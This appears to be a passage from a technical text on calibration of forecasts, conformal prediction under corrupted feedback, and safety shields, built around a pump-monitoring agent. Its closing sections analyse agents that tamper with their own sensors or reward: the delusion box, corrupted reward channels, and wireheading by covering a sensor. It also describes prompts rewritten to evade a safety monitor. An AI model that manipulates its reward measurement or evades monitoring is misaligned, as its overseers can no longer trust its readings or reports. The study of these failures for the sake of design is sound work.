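For the other 8,740 pumps the filter is right on average, so its ECE over the whole fleet is only about 0.017. That figure would reassure most operators, even though the filter is badly wrong in the cases where it is most confident.

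### Can a forecaster guarantee its own calibration?

A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must believe that it is calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves this for a forecaster who makes a forecast each day after learning the previous outcomes. The test days can be selected by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome. The forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that, as the number of test days grows without limit, the gap between its average forecast and the fraction of those days on which the event occurs shrinks to zero. This is because, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, and the average of such errors tends to zero.

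The theorem does not establish whether the forecaster is actually calibrated. In Dawid's example, a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the days turn out warmer. The forecaster had given each day an independent 50% chance of being warmer than its median, so it has to treat the record as an extraordinary coincidence. It can't correct its forecasts in response without becoming incoherent. The ordinary filter has the same problem. "All pumps with twenty normal readings" is a permissible test set, and the filter's model can't account for the 14% failure rate in that set. Adding stuck sensors to the model fixes this error, but the theorem applies to the larger model too, with the same limitation.

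Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a program for medical diagnosis, and revise or replace them if the record is bad enough, even though doing so is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, found the theorem less troubling because it concerns a limit, which no finite record can contradict, and because a forecaster who had really decided in advance how to respond to every possible record would have no reason to change its mind. But Kadane also said that no human could specify beliefs so completely. The designer of a pump monitor can't do so either, and this favors Dawid's advice in practice.

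Dawid left open whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary can compute each forecast a in advance and make it rain with probability f(a), where f(a) never equals a. Among the days with forecast a, the frequency of rain then approaches f(a) instead of a. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a simpler adversary, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or below. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and errors on days with the same forecast never cancel because they are in the same direction, so the ECE is at least 0.5.

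This trick fails if the adversary must choose the outcome without knowing the exact forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who picks forecasts at random, with suitable probabilities, can make the calibration error arbitrarily small against any sequence of outcomes. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

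Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could calculate the probability of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error.
2. Chance adds an expected error of at most ½√(N/T) over T days. When T is at least N³, this is also at most 1/(2N), so the total is at most 1/N.
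3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game where players may randomize, a single strategy must then exist that does equally well against all of them.

With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to keep the expected error to at most 0.1, and with 100 possible forecasts, a million days are enough to keep it to at most 0.01. The proof shows that the strategy exists but does not construct it. Later work gave explicit procedures.

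An adversary that can influence outcomes and predict an agent's forecasts can keep those forecasts miscalibrated forever, so the agent has to randomize its forecasts and keep each draw secret until the outcome is fixed. The methods that guarantee calibration use only past forecasts and outcomes, so false sensor readings cannot break the guarantee, though false reports of outcomes can. These methods also need no knowledge of the subject, so a good calibration record does not prove expertise. Foster and Hart show that an agent can get the guarantee without discarding what it knows. Their randomized procedure is calibrated and, in the long run, has a Brier score no higher than the refinement score of any forecaster it starts from. If the pump agent learned the true condition of its pumps afterward, such a procedure would replace the filter's 0.00255 with a value close to 0.14.

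### Why calibrated forecasts are safe to act on

Swap regret measures how much more an agent would have earned, in hindsight, under a consistent substitution, such as "whenever you let the pump run, inspect it instead". Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, define it as

max over φ of (1/T) Σ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)]

where aₜ is the action at step t, yₜ is the outcome, u is the agent's utility and φ is a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one.

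An agent that takes the best action for each calibrated forecast has no swap regret. On the steps where the forecast was p, the event happened in a fraction p of cases, so each action would have earned, on average, what the agent calculated. The agent chose the action with the highest calculated average, so no other action would have done better on those steps. The same is true for every other forecast, so no rule for swapping one action for another would have earned more over all the steps. The argument takes the outcomes as given, so it covers the cost of a single step with the pump but not the effect of an overhaul on later steps.

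*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that the squared calibration error equals the forecaster's swap regret when the forecaster's action is its forecast and its payoff is a quadratic score. In the ten-pump example, the best substitution is to state 0.6 instead of 0.8. This lowers the Brier score by 0.02, and that reduction equals the calibration score.

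An agent with known costs needs less than full calibration. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, explain that the forecasts only have to be right on average within each group of cases where the agent takes the same action. In the pump example, the agent's average belief must match the failure rate among the pumps it lets run, among those it inspects and among those it overhauls. They also warn that calibration may fail once the agent considers another relevant fact. For example, forecasts could be calibrated over a whole fleet yet too low for old pumps and too high for new ones.

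### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

Hu and Wu propose measuring miscalibration by the harm it does to decisions. They consider a forecaster who states 0.4 for events that happen 20% of the time and, equally often, 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts.

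Someone who takes an umbrella at a forecast of 0.3 would lose something by relying on these forecasts, so the harm from miscalibration depends on the decision. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the largest average gain from correcting the forecasts, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It always lies between the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and twice the ECE.

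When an agent's costs are known, the same calculation gives the loss. In the ten-pump example, the agent stated 0.8 where the frequency was 0.6. Both are between the pump's one-step boundaries of 0.10 and 0.85, so the agent would inspect either way and the error causes no loss. For pumps with twenty "normal" readings, the filter gave 0.003 where the frequency was 0.14. This error is smaller, but the two values are on opposite sides of the lower boundary. The agent therefore lets these pumps run when it should inspect them, which adds an average of 1.2 per pump to the cost.

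Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to a large decision loss. If it rains on half the days, a forecaster might state 0.499 before every wet day and 0.501 before every dry one. The smooth error per day is at most about 0.0005, because the two forecasts are almost the same. But a person who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above will be wrong every day, and would be right every day with corrected forecasts. A smooth measure suits agents whose behavior changes gradually with the forecast, but the pump's agent switches abruptly at its boundaries.

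### How fast the error can shrink

Against an adversary, the total calibration error over T forecasts typically grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks. The table gives the best known rates for the total error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A lower exponent means the average error shrinks faster.

| Measure, totaled over T forecasts | No method can guarantee less than | Best known guarantee |
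|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | T^0.544 | T^0.663 |
| Smooth calibration error | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| Calibration decision loss | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |

Foster and Vohra's upper bound of T^(2/3) for the ECE was the best known for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount and raised the lower bound to its current value. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit improvement, the exponent of 0.663 in the table. The true exponent is still unknown.

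Ji and Gu settled the rate for the smooth error at √T. Against random coin flips, a forecaster can do far better than √T by shading its forecasts slightly to offset past errors. Ji and Gu's adversary makes rain more likely when there has been more rain than the forecasts implied, and less likely in the opposite case, so offsetting past errors creates new ones. If the accumulated error reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end so that the error can't shrink. A forecaster needs no randomness to reach the √T rate for this measure, because nearby forecasts count as almost the same and an adversary therefore gains little from knowing which side of 0.5 a forecast is on.

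Forecasts about many possible outcomes are much harder to calibrate. Fishelson and colleagues prove that when the number of outcomes is large enough, the number of rounds needed to guarantee an average error of ε grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. An agent can feasibly calibrate its belief about one pump, but it should not expect to calibrate a full distribution over the million states of a twenty-part machine. It is more realistic to match averages only for the actions it might take.

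### Acting only when confidence is high

Many systems act on their own when their confidence is high and otherwise request help. This rule is sensible if the confidence is calibrated at every level. If the confidence contains errors, even ones that average out to zero, the rule tends to select cases where the confidence is too high.

Suppose an agent faces 900 tasks. Its true chance of success is 0.6 on a third of them, 0.7 on another third and 0.8 on the rest. On each task, its stated confidence is equally likely to be 0.1 too low, exactly right or 0.1 too high.

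| Stated confidence | Tasks | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 |

Over all the tasks, average confidence and average success are both 0.70. If the agent acts only when its confidence is at least 0.8, it expects to succeed on 250 of 300 tasks but succeeds on 230. With a threshold of 0.9, it expects 90 successes out of 100 and gets 80. The higher threshold improves the success rate, but the agent is more overconfident on the tasks that remain. Its confidence exceeds its success rate by about 0.05 at a stated confidence of 0.8 and by 0.10 at 0.9.

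Choosing the option that looks best out of several has the same effect. If ten plans each have a 0.7 chance of success and the agent's estimates contain the same errors, the highest estimate will almost always be 0.8. The agent could correct for this by looking up the actual success rate for each level of confidence, as in the table, if it has reliable records of past outcomes.

In the pump example, pumps that pass a confidence threshold are more likely to have stuck sensors. Stuck sensors affect 5% of all pumps but 40% of those with twenty "normal" readings. An operator who skips inspections for the pumps that look safest will therefore skip every pump with a stuck sensor. The operator then won't learn whether those pumps are failing, and will have no outcomes to use in correcting the filter's forecasts.

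## Keeping confidence calibrated when data and feedback are corrupted

Recalibration uses records of past outcomes to correct an agent's stated confidence. Engineers hold some data out of training, compare the agent's stated probabilities with the outcomes in that data, and fit a correction to apply to new cases.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant T, the temperature, which engineers choose to give the best logarithmic score on the held-out data. With T = 2, the pump agent's belief of 0.971 after three warnings becomes 0.85, and a belief of 0.00255 becomes 0.048. Every belief moves toward 0.5, but the more probable condition remains more probable.

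Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose three equally large groups of pumps have stated failure probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the shares that fail are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The first group's corrected value is 0.2. The third group failed less often than the second, so the method merges the two and gives both their average, 0.55.

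Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested isotonic regression and temperature scaling on neural networks, which were often overconfident. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 16.5%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0% and temperature scaling to 1.3%. They assumed that the held-out data and the later data came from the same distribution.

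Corruption breaks that assumption. In a fleet with no stuck sensors, the ordinary filter's belief of 0.00255 after twenty "normal" readings is correct, so a correction fitted on that fleet doesn't change it. In a fleet where 5% of sensors are stuck, 14% of the pumps assigned that belief are failing. The correction's only input is the belief, so its output is the same for both fleets.

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on images in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. They fitted corrections on clean photographs from the same 100 classes, then applied them unchanged to copies with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts. The table gives the ECE of one network, averaged over 15 types of corruption.

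| Images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Rank-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.8% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Mildest corruption | 15.7% | 13.9% | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| Medium corruption | 22.6% | 19.9% | 15.6% | 5.4% |
| Worst corruption | 33.0% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 9.9% |

Even the mildest corruption removed most of the benefit of isotonic regression. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which uses a higher temperature for predictions whose confidence would rank low among the clean images, so the correction becomes stronger if corruption lowers a prediction's confidence. This helped greatly, but the error still grew more than fourfold between the clean images and the most corrupted ones.

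Accuracy can hold up while calibration deteriorates. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image models, recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 54–77% on clean data. On corrupted images of skin lesions, two models still ranked cases well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1, which a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed.

### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor reports a set of values instead of a single probability, and the designer chooses how often the set must contain the true value. Suppose a technician sometimes measures the pump's true vibration with an accurate portable instrument. The score for each visit is the absolute difference between that measurement and the agent's estimate. Nine visits gave these scores, in order of size:

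0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4

For n scores and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine scores and a target of 10%, the threshold is the ninth score, 1.4. If the agent's estimate is now 4.3, the prediction set runs from 2.9 to 5.7.

The next visit will produce a tenth score, and the true value can be outside the set only if that score is the largest of the ten. If all orderings of the scores are equally likely, the new score is the largest with probability 1/10, so the coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee holds whichever model produces the estimates, but a poor model gives larger scores and therefore a wider set.

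Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but readings from before and after a fault are not. If the pump's sensor starts to drift after the ninth visit and adds 2.0 to the estimate, most new scores will exceed 1.4, so the prediction set will usually miss the true value.

### Adjusting the set after each hit or miss

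Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method learns after each prediction whether the set contained the true value, and adjusts the next set accordingly. It replaces the fixed α in the threshold with a working level αₜ, where a lower level gives a wider set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

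The long-run guarantee takes three steps to prove.

1. The working level cannot wander far. Below 0, the set contains every possible value, so the next result must be a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next result must be a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T on the left.
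3. The left side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them. But with γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. A larger γ shortens this period but makes the width of the sets less stable.

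In practice the method can adapt much sooner. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. For Fannie Mae, coverage fell well below the target during the 2008 financial crisis when the level was fixed, but stayed close to it with the adaptive version. Coverage still depended on the choice of score, and the adaptive version's coverage swung much more widely when they stopped scaling errors by the predicted volatility.

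### When the reports are false

The method responds only to reported hits and misses. If some reports are wrong, the update still pushes the reported miss rate toward the target, but the true miss rate settles at a different value.

Suppose the target is 10% and each report has a 5% chance of being flipped, whether it was a hit or a miss. If the true miss rate is m, reported misses consist of true misses that someone reports correctly and hits that someone reports as misses:

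0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.10

The solution is m = 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. The sets are wider than necessary because hits are much more common than misses, so most false reports are hits reported as misses. If the flip rate were 10%, sets that never missed would still be reported as missing 10% of the time. Above that rate, the sets keep widening until they contain every value.

Now suppose that every hit is reported correctly but half of the misses are reported as hits. If the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is 0.5m. The method settles where 0.5m = 0.10, so the true miss rate is 20%. This could happen if the plant checked predictions against the pump's own sensor instead of the technician's instrument, because a fault would often distort both the prediction and the reading used to check it. This case is more dangerous because the reported miss rate matches the designer's 10% target.

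*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyzes the problem for any sequence of false reports, using a version of the method that adjusts the score threshold directly. Its bound on the damage depends partly on the difference between the number of hits reported as misses and misses reported as hits. In the example with 5% flips, these are 4.7% and 0.3% of all rounds, and the difference of 4.4 points equals the gap between the target and the true miss rate.

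The first repair, filtering, ignores reports that cannot be true. If no score can exceed a limit B and the threshold is at or above B, the set contains everything, so a miss is impossible and the method ignores any report of one. Likewise, it ignores a reported hit when the set is empty. This stops the threshold from growing or shrinking without limit, but the method still accepts every report while the threshold is in its normal range. Filtering therefore does little for the 5% example unless the threshold often reaches one of its limits.

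The second repair, active compensation, also estimates how often reports are false. On some rounds, the agent issues a set that contains everything or nothing. It already knows the correct result for these sets, so any other report must be false. About 90% of these probe rounds use the full set and 10% the empty one, which keeps their miss rate close to the target.

Once the agent has estimated the flip rate p, it replaces each report, coded 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, with

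(report − p) / (1 − 2p)

If each report has a 5% chance of being flipped (p = 0.05), a reported miss counts as 1.056 misses and a reported hit as −0.056. A true miss then counts as 0.95 × 1.056 − 0.05 × 0.056 = 1 on average, and a true hit as 0, so the reporting errors cancel in the long run.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for random flips at any rate below one half, this brings the true miss rate to the target as both the record and the number of probe rounds grow. Under their bounds for the other two methods, the miss rate could stay off target by up to 2p without repair and, with filtering, by up to p times the share of rounds in the normal range.

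They also cover false reports that come in long runs, as they might from a stuck sensor. The agent divides time into blocks, probes once at the start of each block to check whether reports are true, and assumes the result holds until the next probe. The remaining error depends on the share of rounds in a block where that assumption is wrong. An intruder who recognized the probes could make the bound useless by answering them truthfully and lying the rest of the time.

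In the first experiment, a network classified 10,000 photographs into 100 classes. Reports were randomly flipped, and the target coverage was 90%. As the flip rate rose, the unrepaired method's coverage approached 100% and its prediction sets grew to include nearly every class. Filtering reduced this growth, but the sets were still too large. After only 50 probe rounds, active compensation kept coverage close to 90% at every flip rate tested and did almost as well as a version given the true flip rate.

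The second experiment involved predicting people's ratings of 15,557 photographs. Half of all reports were false, and the false reports came in long runs. Active compensation still came close to the target when probes were frequent. With longer gaps between probes, its information became outdated and the sets grew too wide. Very frequent probing also increased the average set size, because most probe rounds use the full set.

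### Feedback that comes only sometimes

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, a doctor might choose the correct diagnosis from a program's list, but reply only "none of these" if it is missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies this case. The agent sees the true value if its prediction set contains it, and otherwise learns only that the set missed it.

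Yang and colleagues' algorithm chooses at random among a fixed list of thresholds, favoring those that have done well. After a hit, it can compute how every other threshold would have done, but after a miss, it can infer only that all narrower sets would have missed too. They state a bound on how far the miss rate can exceed the target, even against an adversary that responds to the agent. But one term in the bound, when written out, equals that excess, so the bound alone does not prove that the excess disappears.

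The evidence is therefore mainly experimental. On an image task with a target miss rate of 15% and 50,000 rounds, the actual miss rate approached the target in both stable and changing conditions. An algorithm that received every label also approached the target, with smaller sets.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the agent no feedback on its predictions. In each round, the agent either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label. It asks at random, on a share T^(−1/3) of T rounds, which is 5% when T is 8,000. Each label shows how every threshold would have performed in that round, and the algorithm gives it a large weight to make up for the rounds without labels.

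The coverage guarantee comes from the way the algorithm scores thresholds. A set that contains the label earns between a chosen number β and 1, with more for a tighter threshold, and a miss or a request earns nothing. The full set always earns β, so the best threshold averages at least β. Coverage is at least the algorithm's average reward, which in expectation falls short of the best threshold's by no more than

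(2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where K is the number of thresholds. With 32 thresholds and β = 0.95, the guaranteed coverage is only 71% after 8,000 rounds but 90% after a million.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 classes of risk. The monitor's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. On the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72%, counting requests for labels as misses, and the average set contained three of the 14 classes. Gibbs and Candès's method, which was given every label, reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

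Random requests will also reach some pumps whose stuck sensors make them look safe. But the guarantee assumes that the agent's actions do not influence the data. This assumption fails for the pump, because an inspection that leads to an overhaul changes all later readings.

### What an average can hide

Misses can occur consecutively even if the miss rate over a long record is 10%. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the working level in Gibbs and Candès's method falls from 0.1 to below zero only after 23 misses in a row. If 207 hits follow, the level returns to 0.1, and the miss rate over the 230 steps is exactly 10%. An intruder who could corrupt 23 steps out of every 230 might make the agent wrong throughout each attack without changing the average miss rate.

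Gibbs and Candès analyze a milder form of this problem, in which a hidden state of the environment affects how hard the predictions are. The overall miss rate is correct, but the rate within a given hidden state can stay too high or too low. This bias is small if the right working level changes little from one step to the next, but a sudden sensor fault would change that level abruptly.

Averages over a fleet have the same weakness. Suppose the agent reports the set {sound} for the 1,260 pumps in the earlier fleet with twenty "normal" readings, and is right about every other pump. Its miss rate is 1.75%, far below a 10% target, but it is wrong about every failing pump among those 1,260.

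Yang and colleagues review several earlier methods that offer guarantees for shorter periods or smaller groups. Gibbs and Candès (2024) combine copies of their method that use different step sizes, which gives a guarantee for every time window of a given length under mild smoothness conditions. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) provide guarantees for windows of all lengths at once. Bastani and colleagues (2022) guarantee coverage within groups that the designer lists in advance.

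A group guarantee could expose the problem with the 1,260 pumps, because the agent can see which pumps have given twenty "normal" readings. The agent could not set one up for "pumps with a stuck sensor", because it doesn't know which those are. These methods also learn from reported outcomes, so false reports can mislead them.

Coverage also does not determine what to do. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that an agent should take the action with the best worst-case payoff within the set if it wants a high-probability guarantee on its payoff and knows only the set's average coverage. For the set {sound, failing}, that action is to overhaul the pump. An agent with a well-calibrated belief of 0.14 would inspect the pump instead, because inspection is cheaper on average given the probabilities, which the set leaves out.

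### Conformal methods in planning

In planning, designers mostly use conformal sets to rule out dangerous actions and leave the choice among the rest to another method. A component that blocks actions this way is called a shield. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds shields to POMCP, the planner that simulates possible futures, so that it can avoid other moving agents whose behavior is unknown.

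A shield can also work from the agent's belief, but this requires a model of how the state produces observations, as *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out. A conformal shield instead needs past cases with known outcomes. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) applies the same idea to warnings. From a sequence of noisy observations, its monitor predicts "safe", "unsafe" or, when it cannot distinguish between them, both. The prediction includes the correct answer with a chosen probability.

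*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) obtains a guarantee about the true state by using conformal prediction to bound the error of the state estimate at every checked moment of a run, then enlarging the obstacles to allow for that error. If a robot's estimated position stays within half a meter of its true position throughout 95% of runs, the controller keeps the estimate at least an extra half meter from every obstacle. The robot then avoids the real obstacles for the whole run with probability at least 95%.

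The past cases used for calibration determine what the guarantee covers. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a backup controller should take over from a robot that might spill a bottle. Its calibration data consist only of runs that ended in a spill, so the guarantee applies to the dangerous cases rather than to an average dominated by safe ones. The guarantee does not limit how often the backup takes over unnecessarily.

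These guarantees still depend on the new runs resembling the old ones. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to an agent's beliefs, states the basic result for independent draws from a single distribution. If an intruder starts falsifying the robot's position readings after calibration, the estimate can be wrong by far more than half a meter, and the extra distance no longer protects the robot.

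## Agents whose actions change their own sensors

An agent can cause false readings in its own sensors, as faults and intruders can. In the observation model O(s′, a, o), the probability of a reading depends on the agent's last action as well as on the state, so the agent can change its readings by acting on the sensor. This does no harm if the agent uses readings only as evidence and knows how its actions affect them. But if the agent is rewarded for the readings themselves, it can raise its reward either by improving the state or by changing the sensor, and changing the sensor may be easier.

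When an agent's actions can corrupt its own sensors, the contamination rate depends on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns, so a fixed rate does not describe the corruption. A sensor that gave true readings throughout testing may stop doing so once the agent discovers how to alter it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study an extreme case, the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a function d that turns the true observation o into d(o). Initially, d leaves every observation unchanged.

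The agents are idealized. They have unlimited computing power and assign a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate. Ring and Orseau compare four of them:

- A reward seeker maximizes a number that arrives as part of its observation. It sets the box to show the highest possible number.
- A goal seeker wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and the test for success uses only its observations. It has the box produce the shortest sequence that passes the test.
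- A prediction seeker earns a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It does not keep using the box, because observations it has written itself tell it nothing about the world outside.

An agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. If the reward seeker expects an average reward of r̄ (out of 1) without the box, it starts using the box once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The goal seeker values success half as much for each step of delay, so it may use the box at a much lower probability. If reaching the goal takes ten real steps and producing the false observations takes three, a probability of 2⁻⁷ (just under 1%) is enough.

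The reward seeker can falsify only its reward and still observe everything else, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to give up their real observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But an agent that resists the delusion box is not necessarily useful. For example, a knowledge seeker might prefer to find out how a pump breaks when the plant operator wants it to keep working.

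### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider a milder problem in which some states give a false reward and the agent does not know which. In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function Cₛ, and the agent receives

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" includes the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The paper measures an agent's performance by regret, the gap in true reward between that agent and one that knows which rewards are false.

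If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all the resulting worlds. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world then has a mirror world in which the true reward in state s is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s), and the corruption cancels the reversal. The agent receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t over t steps, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, the robot can't tell whether the shower's reward or the reward for baking cakes is false.

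Suppose the designers know that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high rewards are common. A Bayesian agent could use the observed reward as evidence and maximize the expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can still lose almost all the available reward. If n states might be corrupt but only two are, its long-run worst-case regret per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states.

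The agent visits every state and settles in the one it believes is best. In another world that fits the same observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while a state that looked poor is the best. As with the pump and the imitating sensor, careful updating cannot correct the mistake, because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, and no later observation will reveal the error.

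Everitt and colleagues describe a richer kind of data, decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, the same number required for false sensors.

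For example, take two states with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. If the reports received in both states give the first state's reward as 0 and the second's as 1, those must be the true values, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. If the report in each state covers only that state's own reward, three of the four combinations of rewards remain possible.

When such data are unavailable, the agent can limit its loss by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ, a method called quantilizing. With the best choice of δ, and under the same assumptions as before, regret per step is at most

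1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where n is now the total number of states. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Randomizing helps because a false high reward attracts an agent that always picks the maximum, but is only one of many options for an agent that picks at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One to four good squares had a true reward of 0.9 each, and the rest had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error.

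| Good squares | Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square, and its observed reward averaged 0.92. Quantilizing did much better when good squares outnumbered the corrupt one, though results varied widely because some runs still ended on the corrupt square. With one good square and a high threshold, it gained almost nothing. The formula does not cover this grid, where most squares have low rewards.

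The theory also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. Everitt and colleagues left open the cases where the state is hidden or where the agent can influence the corruption, for example by using a delusion box.

### Paying for readings or for beliefs

Suppose an operator pays the pump's agent 50 for each "normal" reading, and the agent pays for inspections and overhauls. Even a sound pump gives a "warning" one step in ten, so an agent that leaves the sensor alone earns at most 45 per step on average. If the agent covers the sensor so that it always gives "normal", it earns 50 per step and can stop maintaining the pump.

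Africa and Ting (2025) prove a general version in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of one's own reward. Suppose an agent in any state can manipulate the measurement to get the maximum reward of 1, while actions that leave the measurement alone produce at most r on average, with r below 1. Manipulating is then better by at least 1 − r in every state, however much the agent discounts the future. For the pump, r is 0.9, so 1 − r is a tenth, and a tenth of 50 is the difference of 5.

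The operator would prefer to base the reward on the pump's true condition but cannot see it. At the end of each step, the operator could instead give the agent a reward of 50 times the agent's own probability that the pump is sound. If the agent's filter accounts for the effect of covering the sensor, it treats a covered sensor like a stuck one, and a "normal" reading doesn't change the agent's belief. Covering the sensor then can't raise the agent's probability that the pump is sound on average, and it removes the warnings that show when to inspect.

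| Payment per step | Sensor left alone | Sensor covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for a "normal" reading | At most 45 | 50 |
| 50 × probability that the pump is sound; filter allows for the cover | 49.1 | 47.6 |
| 50 × probability that the pump is sound; filter ignores the cover | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The last two rows subtract maintenance costs, using the earlier long-run figures of 0.86 per step with a working sensor and 2.39 without one. In the last row, the ordinary filter treats each "normal" as a reading from a working sensor, as it did with the stuck sensor. An agent that plans with this filter has no reason to cover the sensor, because its model predicts that covering it has no effect. But an agent that learns by trial and error might cover it by chance, find that its pay rises, and keep covering it.

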